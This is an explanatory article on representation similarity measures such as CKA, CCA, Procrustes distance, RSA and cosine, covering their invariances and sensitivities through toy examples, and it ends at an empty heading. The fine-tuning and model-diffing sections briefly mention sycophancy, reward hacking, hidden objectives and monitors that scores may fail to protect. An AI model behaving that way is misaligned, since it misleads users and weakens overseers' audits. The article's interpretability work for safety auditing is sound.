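# Hidden invariances of representation similarity measures and claims of model convergence

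## Comparing the internal representations of two models

A representation similarity measure quantifies how alike the internal representations of two neural networks are. Researchers give both networks the same inputs, record the activations of one layer in each, and reduce the two recordings to a single number. Common measures include centred kernel alignment (CKA), canonical correlation analysis (CCA), Procrustes distance, neighbour overlap and cosine similarity. Machine-learning researchers use them to study whether separately trained networks develop the same internal organisation, and how much a network changes with extra training. Neuroscientists similarly compare brain areas, individuals and species. Two measures can give conflicting results for the same pair of networks, because each is insensitive to some differences and magnifies others. A claim that two models have become more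 alike therefore depends partly on which measure is used.

Comparing two models' outputs is easier than comparing their internal representations, because an output has a fixed meaning. If two image classifiers both give "cat" a probability of 0.9, they agree. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of both approaches, points out that networks that behave alike may still have quite different activations. If they behave differently, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference. This matters to anyone who wants to apply a tool built on one network's activations to another network.

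### Activations as a matrix

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, its activations. Each position in the output list is a dimension (also called a coordinate or a neuron), and a layer of a large language model typically has thousands of them. When a fixed set of inputs is run through the network, one layer's activations can be stacked into a matrix with one row per input and one column per dimension. This matrix is the layer's representation of those inputs.

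Comparing language models also requires a choice of tokens, the words or pieces of words into which a model splits text. Each model computes a separate list of activations for each token, but different models split the same sentence differently, so their rows would not line up. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by keeping only the activations for the last token of each prompt, from which a model predicts what comes next. A representation, and any score computed from it, therefore depends on the choice of inputs, layer and token as well as on the network.

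A toy example with invented numbers illustrates most of what follows. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and receives four words. The second column of the table shows the layer's raw activations, and the others show altered versions of them.

| Input | Raw | Centred | Centred, then rotated by 53° | Centred, first coordinate divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (13, 6) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 1) |
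| dog | (13, 4) | (3, −1) | (2.6, 1.8) | (1, −1) |
| car | (7, 6) | (−3, 1) | (−2.6, −1.8) | (−1, 1) |
| truck | (7, 4) | (−3, −1) | (−1, −3) | (−1, −1) |

### Why the coordinates do not correspond

Subtracting one network's matrix from another's does not give a meaningful comparison, because nothing ties the first dimension of one network to the first dimension of the other. Training starts from random numbers, and which neuron ends up in which role is largely an accident. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, doesn't change what the network computes. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), an early paper on this problem, tried to pair up the neurons of separately trained networks, first one to one, then one to many, then many to many.

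In transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, the freedom extends beyond reordering to rotation. Successive layers add their results to a running list of activations, and one can rotate the whole list and apply the same rotation to the weights that write to it and read from it. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that individual coordinates in this list have no special meaning. Specialists say that such a representation has no privileged basis. The two networks may also have different widths, in which case their coordinates can't be paired one to one.

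The rows of the two matrices do correspond. Row 7 in each is the response to the same input, so a measure can compare how the inputs are positioned relative to one another in each matrix. The rotated version in the table has no coordinate that matches either original coordinate, but cat and dog are still 2 units apart, and cat and car are still 6 units apart.

### Centring, Gram matrices and effective dimension

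Centring means subtracting each column's mean, so that the average activation becomes zero. The raw columns above have means of 10 and 5, and subtracting these gives the centred version. This removes an offset shared by all four words, so the distances between them don't change.

The effect is easiest to see in the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between all pairs of inputs. An inner product multiplies two inputs coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. After centring, it is 3 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 8 for cat and dog, and −10 for cat and truck. The sign shows whether two inputs lie on the same side of the average (positive) or on opposite sides (negative). Before centring, the same two entries are 193 and 115, and every other entry is positive too, because the offset shared by all inputs outweighs the difference between animals and vehicles.

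Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, based their approach on comparing such tables instead of neurons. A Gram matrix has one row and one column per input, so two networks of different widths yield tables of the same size whose entries correspond. Rotation changes none of the entries. In the rotated version, the entry for cat and dog is still 1 × 2.6 + 3 × 1.8 = 8.

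Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The centred columns have variances of 9 and 1, so the direction that separates animals from vehicles accounts for 90% of the total. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. Here the principal components coincide with the columns. In the rotated version, the columns have variances of 3.88 and 6.12, and the first principal component lies at an angle to both, but it still accounts for 9 of the 10 units of variance.

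Effective dimension estimates how many directions carry most of the variance. The usual formula, the participation ratio, takes the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the principal components and divides the square of their sum by the sum of their squares:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

For the toy layer this ratio is 10² / (9² + 1²), or about 1.2, so the layer's two dimensions amount to little more than one in practice. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) treats the ratio as a soft count of dimensions. If *n* directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio equals *n*, and if the variance of one of the *n* shrinks a little, the ratio falls a little below *n*. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, gives the example of ten dimensions of which two hold 95% of the variance, and describes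 the effective dimension as close to two. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) computes the ratio on centred data because the shared mean otherwise dominates the result. Without centring, the toy layer's ratio is 1.04, which mostly reflects the offset.

### Invariance and sensitivity

An invariance of a measure is a change to a representation that leaves the score exactly the same. The changes that come up again and again are these (angles are those between two inputs as seen from zero):

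| Change | What to do to the activations | Distances between inputs | Angles between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | swap columns | same | same |
| Orthogonal transformation | rotate or reflect | same | same |
| Isotropic scaling | multiply everything by one positive number | all grow or shrink by that factor | same |
| Shift | add one fixed list of numbers to every row | same | generally change |
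| Invertible linear transformation | mix and stretch the dimensions in any reversible way | generally change | generally change |

A measure with no invariances would be useless for most purposes, since two copies of one network would count as different as soon as somebody renumbered the neurons in one of them. A measure with too many invariances is just as bad. The last row of the table is the hard case, and Kornblith and colleagues give arguments on both sides. The argument for ignoring the changes in that row is that the next layer can undo any reversible mixing by adjusting its weights, so the network's output need not change.

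Their objection has two parts. The first is that stretching destroys information about the arrangement of the inputs. In the last version in the toy table, dividing the first coordinate by 3 makes cat as close to car as to dog and raises the effective dimension from 1.2 to 2. Stretching also affects training, because the simplest (linear) networks learn first along the directions of largest variance. The second part is a theorem. Suppose a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, and no input's row is a combination of the other rows. Then some reversible mixing turns any such arrangement of the inputs into any other, so a score that ignores all reversible mixing must give every such network the same value. The objection seems decisive for wide layers and few inputs. With many more inputs than dimensions, the theorem does not apply, and the remaining disagreement is about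 whether the amount of variance along a direction matters.

The survey by Klabunde and colleagues gives the general rule that a measure should be invariant to exactly those changes under which the user regards two representations as equivalent. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They score two representations by how well each can reconstruct the other, and prove that allowing more flexible reconstructions never lowers the score. Two networks may therefore look distinct under rigid rotations and identical under more flexible maps, and neither result is wrong. They reject a universal measure and leave the user to define "similar".

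Whether a similarity measure should ignore rotations depends on the purpose of the comparison. It should ignore them if the question is whether two networks both separate animals from vehicles. It should detect them if the goal is to train a probe (a small classifier that detects a concept from the activations) on one network and run it unchanged on another, because the probe relies on particular coordinates and a rotation would break it.

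A measure's sensitivity is how far its score moves in response to a change that it does not ignore. Suppose we swap the second coordinates of cat and dog in the centred toy layer. The split between animals and vehicles stays the same, but the new second column is uncorrelated with the old one. A score that weights directions by their variance hardly moves, because the unchanged direction holds 90% of the variance, while a score that counts both directions equally drops by half. Two measures can differ in sensitivity even if they share all the invariances in the table above. For example, one may use the distances between all pairs of inputs and the other only each input's few nearest neighbours. Interpreting a score of 0.8 therefore requires knowing the measure's sensitivity as well as its invariances.

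### Three kinds of claim

Researchers use these scores, along with some finer-grained tools, to support three kinds of claims. The first is that models converge as they improve. The second is about how much fine-tuning changed a model and which layers it changed most. The third is that two models share a feature or that one of them lacks it.

The best-known convergence claim is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models approach a common representation of reality as they become more capable. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, distinguish a weak form of convergence, in which models arrive at the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong form, in which the representations themselves become alike. Similarity scores are the usual evidence for the strong form. The question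 matters to alignment researchers because much of what they know about the insides of models comes from studying one model, often a small one, in the hope that the lessons carry over. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares this practice to biologists' reliance on fruit flies and mice. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) warns that if networks do not share their structure, the field may be wasting much effort and should study the models of real interest directly. Suppose a team finds a direction in one model's activations that is associated with deception. The team has some hope of finding its counterpart in the next model without starting over if strong convergence holds. But if only the weak form holds, Barez and colleagues note, even a complete understanding of one model may fail to generalise to others.

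Claims about fine-tuning concern a single model before and after further training on a narrower set of data. Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant this way, and *Diff Mining* (2026) observes that many safety-relevant behaviours emerge at this stage, including sycophancy and reward hacking, in which a model meets its training objective in a way its developers did not intend. An auditor looking for a hidden objective would like to know how much changed inside the model and in which layers, to decide where to look first. A finding of little change also supports reusing probes and monitors built for the earlier version, but only to the extent that the similarity score detects the changes that would break them. A score that ignores rotations can show no change after an update that breaks every probe.

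The third kind of claim is narrower and concerns individual features or mechanisms that differ between two models. A feature is usually a direction in a layer's activations that goes with a recognisable concept, such as refusing a request. Looking for these differences is called model diffing, after the programs that show a software developer which lines of code have changed. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) argues that safety tests written by people cover only the risks those people thought of, whereas a list of what is new in a model might reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) adds that a new release often has a different architecture from the model it replaces, so auditors need methods that work across different widths as well as between two versions of one model. Model diffing also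 requires deciding when two directions count as the same feature. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an existing feature, and Barez and colleagues caution that a common family of diffing methods cannot yet tell a rotated feature from a new one.

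## What each measure computes and what it ignores

Most similarity measures follow one of two strategies. CCA and Procrustes distance look for a mapping that aligns the dimensions of one network with those of the other, and score the fit. CKA and representational similarity analysis (RSA) tabulate how similar every pair of inputs is within each network and compare the tables, so they need no mapping. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) draws this division and proves that Procrustes distance can also be computed from such tables.

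CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance can all be written using the cross-covariance between two centred representations X and Y. This is a table with one row per dimension of X and one column per dimension of Y, where each entry measures how strongly the two dimensions vary together across the inputs. Its singular value decomposition gives matched pairs of directions, one in X and one in Y, ranked by how strongly they covary. In the formulas below, the singular values s₁, s₂, … are the strengths of these pairs, λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of X along its principal components, and μ₁, μ₂, … are the variances of Y along its own.

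### A four-input example

Take four inputs and three patterns of activation across them:

u = (1, 1, −1, −1)
v = (1, −1, 1, −1)
w = (1, −1, −1, 1)

Each pattern splits the four inputs into two pairs in a different way. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two are correlated. We write [u, v] for a layer whose two columns are different patterns u and v. In such a layer, the inputs sit at the corners of a square. The table compares pairs of these layers.

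| Layers compared | Linear CKA | Mean CCA | Procrustes similarity | Mean paired cosine | RSA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [u, v] and [u + 10, v] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 | 1 | 1 |
| [u, v] and [10u, v] | 0.71 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1 |
| [u, v] and [u, w] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| [10u, v] and [10u, w] | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| [10u, v] and [10w, v] | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −1 | 0.5 |

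(RSA here is the rank correlation of Euclidean distances, and neighbour overlap uses each input's two nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance.)

In the last three rows, the two layers share exactly one of their two patterns. CKA is 0.5 when the shared pattern is as strong as the other one, almost 1 when it is much stronger, and almost 0 when it is much weaker. CCA is 0.5 in all three rows.

### Centred kernel alignment

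To compute linear CKA, centre both representations and form their Gram matrices. Multiply the two matrices entry by entry and add up the products. Up to a constant, this sum is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Then do the same for each matrix paired with itself, and divide the first sum by the geometric mean of those two. The result lies between 0 and 1, and is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices if one reads each as a long list of numbers. The cross-covariance gives the same value:

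CKA = (s₁² + s₂² + …) / (√(λ₁² + λ₂² + …) × √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …))

For [u, v] and [10u, v], the singular values are 10 and 1. The variances are both 1 in the first layer, and 100 and 1 in the second. CKA is therefore 101 / (√2 × √10001), or about 0.71.

Kornblith and colleagues show why CKA is sensitive to strong directions. It compares every principal component of one network with every principal component of the other, and weights each squared correlation by the product of the two variances. In the fourth row of the table, u has 100 times the variance of v in one layer and of w in the other. The match on u therefore gets 10,000 times the weight of the comparison between v and w, so whether v and w agree has little effect on the CKA score.

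In the third row, the whole score of 0.5 comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrices, where each input is paired with itself. In [u, v], the opposite corners of the square are inputs 1 and 4, and inputs 2 and 3. In [u, w], they are inputs 1 and 3, and inputs 2 and 4. No pair is opposite in both, so multiplying the Gram matrices entry by entry gives zero everywhere off the diagonal. The diagonal matters much less with thousands of inputs. Debiased CKA, covered in a later section on chance scores, corrects for it and gives −0.5 here.

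*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) interprets similarity measures in terms of what can be decoded from each network. It considers fitting a linear readout (a weighted sum of a layer's dimensions) from each network to a random target, with one number per input. The agreement between the two readouts, averaged over many uncorrelated targets and normalised, equals linear CKA if the fit penalises large weights. If the fit instead penalises the size of the readout's output, it equals the mean squared canonical correlation. CKA mostly ignores faint directions because they need large weights to have any effect, and the fit penalises those weights.

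An average over targets can hide a complete failure on one of them. A linear readout recovers v perfectly from [10u, v] but cannot recover it at all from [10u, w], even though the CKA between the two representations is 0.9999. Harvey and colleagues also define best-case and worst-case agreement, measured on the targets where the two networks agree most and least.

Kernel CKA replaces the inner products in the Gram matrices with another measure of how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d² / 2σ²), where d is the distance between the two inputs' activations. The kernel equals 1 when d is 0 and falls toward 0 as d grows, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. A small σ makes the score depend on local structure, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes, because all but the closest pairs get values near 0. Kornblith and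 colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance, so RBF CKA stays the same when all activations are multiplied by the same number, whereas with a fixed σ the score would change.

In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) study the distance between the two centred Gram matrices without CKA's normalisation. The squared distance is HSIC(X, X) + HSIC(Y, Y) − 2 HSIC(X, Y), with each Gram matrix first divided by the number of neurons. Unlike CKA, it changes when one network's activations are scaled up. Without the normalisation, however, it has an unbiased estimator, and Xiong and colleagues prove that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has one.

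### Canonical correlation analysis and its variants

CCA finds the weighted sum of X's dimensions and the weighted sum of Y's dimensions that correlate most strongly across the inputs. It repeats this, keeping each new pair uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until it has as many pairs as the narrower network has dimensions. Researchers summarise the correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, … by their mean or mean square.

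CCA can also be computed by whitening both representations, which means rescaling every principal component to variance 1, and then taking the singular values of their cross-covariance as the canonical correlations. Kornblith and colleagues use this to show that the mean squared canonical correlation is CKA on whitened representations, times a factor that depends only on the two widths. Whitening undoes any reversible mixing and stretching, so CCA scores [u, v] and [10u, v] as identical. It also erases the difference between the last two rows of the table. Kornblith and colleagues regard this invariance as a defect, because networks trained from different random starts tend to agree on their large principal components, and distances dominated by those components are useful for tasks such as judging whether two images look alike.

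The theorem on wide layers from the previous section applies when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. It relies on an invertible matrix that turns one representation, X, into any other, Y. No row of X is a linear combination of the others, so we can extend its rows to a basis. We can do the same for Y, and the required matrix maps the first basis to the second.

Centring lowers the threshold by one, because centred rows sum to zero. With four inputs, three dimensions are therefore enough, and [u, v, w] has a mean CCA of 1 with three columns of random numbers. For two layers of 4,096 dimensions, CCA is always 1 with up to 4,097 inputs. As more inputs are added, this forced agreement shrinks gradually. Two layers of width p compared on n inputs still share at least 2p − (n − 1) directions perfectly, whatever the networks have learned, so removing the forced agreement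 takes about twice as many inputs as dimensions.

CCA is also sensitive to directions with very little variance. Whitening scales these up to the same variance as the others, which amplifies their noise, and *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that small perturbations can then change the result. Two variants of CCA are meant to fix this.

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) keeps only enough principal components to explain a fixed share of each network's variance, commonly 99%, and runs CCA on those. It ignores an invertible linear transformation only if it keeps the same directions after the transformation. In [10u, v], the column 10u holds 99.01% of the variance, so a 99% threshold drops v. It also drops w from [10u, w], so SVCCA gives the pair a score of 1. With a 99.5% threshold, SVCCA keeps both columns of each matrix and gives 0.5.

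Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) takes a weighted mean of all the canonical correlations. The weight of each canonical direction is the sum, over the neurons of one chosen network, of the absolute inner product between that direction's activations and the neuron's. For [10u, v] and [10u, w], the weights are in the ratio 10 to 1 and PWCCA is 0.91, which lies between the CCA and CKA scores. The score depends on which network the weights come from. For [10u, v] and [u, w], it is 0.91 with weights from [10u, v] and 0.5 with weights from [u, w]. A sum of absolute values over individual neurons also generally changes when the axes rotate, so PWCCA, unlike CCA, is not invariant to rotation.

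Linear regression is also asymmetric. It predicts one network's activations from the other's, and the score is the share of variance explained. If u, v and w are uncorrelated and have equal variance, [u, w] predicts 99% of the variance of [10u, v], but [10u, v] predicts only 50% of the variance of [u, w]. The score doesn't change under any invertible linear transformation of the predicting network's activations, but it can change when the predicted network's activations are transformed.

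### Procrustes distance and the triangle inequality

Procrustes distance allows only rotations and reflections. One centres both representations, finds the orthogonal transformation that brings Y as close as possible to X, and measures what is left. The singular value decomposition supplies the best transformation directly, with no iterative search. The squared distance that remains, averaged over inputs, is

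(λ₁ + λ₂ + …) + (μ₁ + μ₂ + …) − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …)

For [u, v] and [10u, v] this is 2 + 101 − 22 = 81, because each input's first coordinate differs by 9. The distance grows if one network's activations are simply larger. To remove that dependence, researchers first divide each representation by its overall size. The normalised distance contains the same information as the Procrustes similarity shown in the example:

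Procrustes similarity = (s₁ + s₂ + …) / (√(λ₁ + λ₂ + …) × √(μ₁ + μ₂ + …))

One network can be rotated onto another of different width if the narrower one is padded with columns of zeros, and Harvey, Larsen and Williams show that the formulas above already give the right value for unequal widths. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) instead projects both systems to a common number of dimensions before comparing them, and treats that number as a separate choice. It cannot exceed one less than the number of inputs, because centred data have no more independent directions than that. This projection can discard variance, which padding avoids.

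Their main result is that Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance between the two centred Gram matrices. The Bures distance comes from quantum information theory, where a closely related quantity, fidelity, measures how well two quantum states can be told apart. The normalised Bures similarity likewise equals the Procrustes similarity. Aligning the activations by rotation therefore gives the same number as comparing the Gram matrices directly. CKA uses exactly the same information about the two networks but compares the Gram matrices differently.

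*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to prefer distances like this one when comparing many networks. A proper distance satisfies the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The usual scores based on CKA, CCA and RSA can't be relied on for this because they don't satisfy the inequality. For example, with three layers [u], [u, v] and [v], CKA is 0.71 between the middle layer and each of the others, and 0 between the outer two. Using 1 − CKA as a distance, the distances through the middle layer add up to 0.59, but the direct distance is 1. A clustering algorithm could therefore group all three layers together because of the middle one, even though the outer two have nothing in common.

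Williams and colleagues prove that the distance left after the best alignment is a proper distance if the allowed alignments preserve distances and form a group, meaning that each can be undone and any two can be combined into another allowed alignment. Rotations with reflections qualify, and so do reorderings of neurons, which give a stricter measure. Arbitrary stretching does not preserve distances, but one can whiten the representations first and then rotate them. This turns mean CCA into a proper distance, the angle whose cosine is the mean canonical correlation. Partial whitening gives a continuous range of measures between Procrustes and CCA. The angle whose cosine is CKA is also a proper distance. In the example above, the angles are 45°, 45° and 90°.

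### Representational similarity analysis and neighbour overlap

RSA, which neuroscientists developed to compare brain regions, builds a table of dissimilarities between all pairs of inputs for each network. Since the table is symmetric, n inputs give n(n − 1)/2 distinct values. RSA then correlates the two networks' values. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes RSA as a framework with one interchangeable function for comparing inputs and another for comparing tables.

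The changes RSA ignores depend on the dissimilarity measure and on how the two lists of dissimilarities are compared. With Euclidean distances, RSA ignores shifts and rotations. If the lists are then compared by Spearman's rank correlation, the traditional choice, RSA also ignores any change to the representation that preserves the order of the distances. Another common dissimilarity is one minus the correlation between two inputs' activations, taken across neurons. RSA with this dissimilarity is not invariant to rotation, because the mean across neurons depends on the choice of axes.

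In the fourth row of the example, every distance within a layer is 2, 20 or about 20.1. Rank correlation gives the gap between 20 and 20.1 the same weight as the gap between 2 and 20, and its value is 0.5. Pearson correlation of the squared distances is 0.9998, almost the same as CKA.

RSA is identical to CKA if one uses squared Euclidean distances, subtracts the row and column means from each distance table, and computes the cosine between the results. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* uses this equivalence to apply its CKA results to RSA. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) point out in *Contravariance Theory* that ordinary RSA differs because it leaves out the diagonal and subtracts one overall mean. The effect is large with four inputs. In the third row of the example, no pair of inputs is far apart in both layers, so RSA is −0.5 while CKA is 0.5.

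Neighbour overlap discards even more. For each input, it lists the k nearest other inputs in each network and computes the fraction that appear in both lists, then averages this fraction over inputs. *ReSi* includes the closely related Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct inputs across the two lists, and rank similarity, which takes the order of the shared neighbours into account. All three measures ignore how distant inputs are arranged, including whether two far-apart clusters have moved further apart.

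The overlap can depend strongly on k. For [10u, v] and [10u, w], it is 1 with k = 1, because each input's nearest neighbour is the one on its own side of u. With k = 2 it falls to 0.5, below the 0.67 expected from random neighbours with so few inputs. The overlap also depends on how "nearest" is defined. Adding 10 to the first column of [u, v] leaves Euclidean neighbours unchanged, but when neighbours are ranked by cosine similarity, the overlap between the original and shifted representations drops to 0.75 at k = 2.

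### Three uses of cosine

Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Papers on language models use it for at least three comparisons, which have little in common beyond the formula.

Paired cosine is the cosine similarity between the two models' activations for the same input, averaged over inputs. It assumes that each coordinate means the same thing in both models. This may be reasonable for a model before and after light fine-tuning, but it is meaningless for two models trained separately. The only notable thing paired cosine ignores is the length of each activation vector. In the example, a shift of 10 in one coordinate lowers it from 1 to 0.07, although the inputs' positions relative to each other stay the same. Centring both representations first would restore it to 1.

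The cosine between two inputs' representations within one model measures how similarly the model represents them. The coordinates need not match across models, because each cosine is computed within one model and rotation does not affect it. Comparing models still requires comparing their tables of cosines, for instance with RSA. A shared offset distorts these cosines just as it distorts inner products. In the toy layer of the previous section, cat and truck have a cosine of 0.996 before centring and −1 after.

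The remaining use compares two extracted directions, such as the direction associated with refusal in a base model and in its fine-tuned version. The resulting cosine describes one feature and implies nothing about the rest of the layer. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so even 0.2 would be far above chance. But the cosine depends only on the directions' coordinates and ignores how the inputs vary along them. The second axes of [10u, v] and [10u, w] point the same way, so their cosine is 1, even though the inputs' values along that axis are v in one representation and w in the other.

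### Invariances side by side

In the next table, "yes" means that the score stays exactly the same when only one of the two representations undergoes the change. The last column refers to any rearrangement of the inputs that preserves the rank order of all pairwise distances.

| Measure | Shift | Isotropic scaling | Rotation | Per-dimension scaling | Any invertible linear map | Monotone change of distances |
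|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| RBF CKA | yes | if σ follows the median distance | yes | no | no | no |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes | if the same directions survive | if the same directions survive | no |
| PWCCA | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Procrustes distance | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Procrustes similarity | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
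| RSA (Euclidean distances, rank correlation) | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Neighbour overlap (Euclidean distances) | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Paired cosine | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Cosines between inputs within one model | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |

A measure that ignored both rotation and per-dimension scaling would ignore every invertible linear map, with the consequences for wide layers described above. This is because any invertible linear map is a rotation, followed by a rescaling of the axes, followed by another rotation. Kornblith and colleagues therefore argue that isotropic scaling is the only kind of scaling a measure should ignore.

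All of these measures are sensitive to bending. *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) gives the example of a flat sheet of inputs that one network keeps flat and another rolls up like a Swiss roll. Distances along the sheet are identical, but CKA and Procrustes distance report a large difference because they measure straight through the roll. The paper's alternative compares how the networks stretch small changes to an input. At each input, it finds the largest and smallest ratios of one network's stretching to the other's across all directions. If the two ratios are equal, the networks differ there only by an overall scale, and the distance is zero. The difference that CKA and Procrustes distance report still matters for some purposes, since a linear probe that works on the flat sheet may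 have no counterpart on the roll.

### How far CKA and Procrustes similarity can diverge

Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity have the same invariances, so any disagreement between them comes from differences in sensitivity. Procrustes similarity adds up the singular values, while CKA adds up their squares, which gives more weight to the strongest shared directions. In the four-input example, squaring only moves the score from 0.99 to 0.9999, but the effect could be larger in real layers, which have many more dimensions.

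Suppose two layers each have one direction with variance 1 and a thousand weak directions with variance 0.001 each, so the weak directions together account for half of each layer's variance. The layers share the strong direction, but the weak directions of one are uncorrelated with those of the other. CKA is then 1/1.001, or about 0.999, while Procrustes similarity is 0.5. The effective dimension of each layer is about 4, so this statistic would hardly reveal the thousand weak directions.

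Harvey, Larsen and Williams derive general limits on how far CKA and Procrustes similarity can differ. The square of Procrustes similarity is at least CKA divided by the geometric mean of the two representations' ranks, and at most CKA times the smaller rank. A representation's rank is the number of directions in which it has any variance. For the two layers just described, a CKA of 0.999 guarantees only that Procrustes similarity is above 0.03. They found that the two scores could differ two- or threefold in simulations with small random matrices, and they advise against treating the scores as interchangeable.

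Yamins and Nayebi give a bound that is more useful when CKA is close to 1. They rescale one representation so that the two Gram matrices have the same overall size, rotate it onto the other, and bound the error that remains. As a fraction of the target's total variance, the squared error is at most

√(2r(1 − CKA) / D)

where D is the target's effective dimension and r is the rank of the difference between the two Gram matrices after rescaling, which is at most the sum of the two widths. For [10u, v] and [10u, w], r is 2 and the bound gives 2%, which is exactly the error that remains. For the layers with a thousand faint directions, r is 2,000 and the bound gives 100%, which is again exact. So the bound cannot be tightened in general, and a CKA of 0.999 is compatible with an error as large as the representation itself.

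Yamins and Nayebi summarise their result by saying that high linear CKA forces high Procrustes similarity, but for wide layers, CKA must be extremely close to 1 to guarantee this. For two 4,096-dimensional layers with an effective dimension of 20, guaranteeing an error below 10% requires a CKA of about 0.99999. The guarantee improves if the number of active directions is fixed and none has very small variance, because the squared error then shrinks in proportion to 1 − CKA rather than to its square root.

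Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between the two networks' linear readouts, and that the reverse doesn't always hold. They therefore call Procrustes the stricter measure. But the guarantee applies to unnormalised distances close to zero, and at intermediate similarity scores either Procrustes or CKA can be higher. If the two layers above share their thousand faint directions but not the strong one, Procrustes similarity is still 0.5 and CKA falls to 0.001.

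## Shifts of all activations or of some of them

CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance all start by centring the activations, so adding the same vector to every row of a representation leaves their scores unchanged. Cosine similarity doesn't centre, so a large offset shared by all inputs can determine its value almost entirely. Centring doesn't remove a shift in the activations of only some inputs. After such a shift, linear CKA can fall close to 0 even though all distances within the shifted group and within the unshifted group stay the same.

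### How a shared mean dominates cosine

Write each input's activations as m + d, where m is the mean over all inputs and d is that input's own deviation. Suppose the deviations all have length r and are at right angles to m and to each other, as random directions in a wide layer roughly are. The cosine between two inputs is then

1 / (1 + (r / |m|)²)

If r is 0.3 times the length of m, two unrelated inputs have a cosine of 0.92. Even two inputs with exactly opposite deviations have a cosine of 0.83.

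Language models have offsets of this size. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the activations of each vocabulary token over its contexts and measures how far these averages lie from their common centre. In OpenAI's GPT-2, the typical distance is about 0.8 times the length of the centre vector in the early and middle layers and 0.3 times in the last layer. In the deeper layers of Google's Gemma-2, it is 0.6 to 0.7 times. By the formula above, unrelated tokens in GPT-2 should have cosines of roughly 0.6 in the earlier layers and 0.9 in the last.

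Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, had already measured similar values directly. The average cosine between randomly chosen words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, and almost 1 in its last layer. The vectors occupy a narrow cone instead of pointing in all directions, which is called anisotropy. This makes raw cosines easy to misread. If two occurrences of a word have a cosine of 0.95 and random words average 0.99, the occurrences are less alike than random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-word average from each score. This corrects the zero point but not the scale. With r at 0.3 times the length of m, the scores still span only 0.17 between opposite and identical deviations. Centring the activations before computing the cosine corrects both.

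The same arithmetic applies to the paired cosine between a model and its fine-tuned version. If the two versions share m but their deviations from it are unrelated, the paired cosine is still 0.92. An offset added by fine-tuning, however, lowers the cosine even though the inputs keep the same arrangement.

Raw cosines are also hard to compare across models because the size of the offset varies so much. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023) found average cosines between random sentences of 0.99 in XLM-R, 0.61 in multilingual BERT and 0.27 in a sentence-embedding model derived from XLM-R. A single outlier dimension contributed 0.89 of XLM-R's 0.99. Among six recent language models in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model.

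### Where the offset comes from

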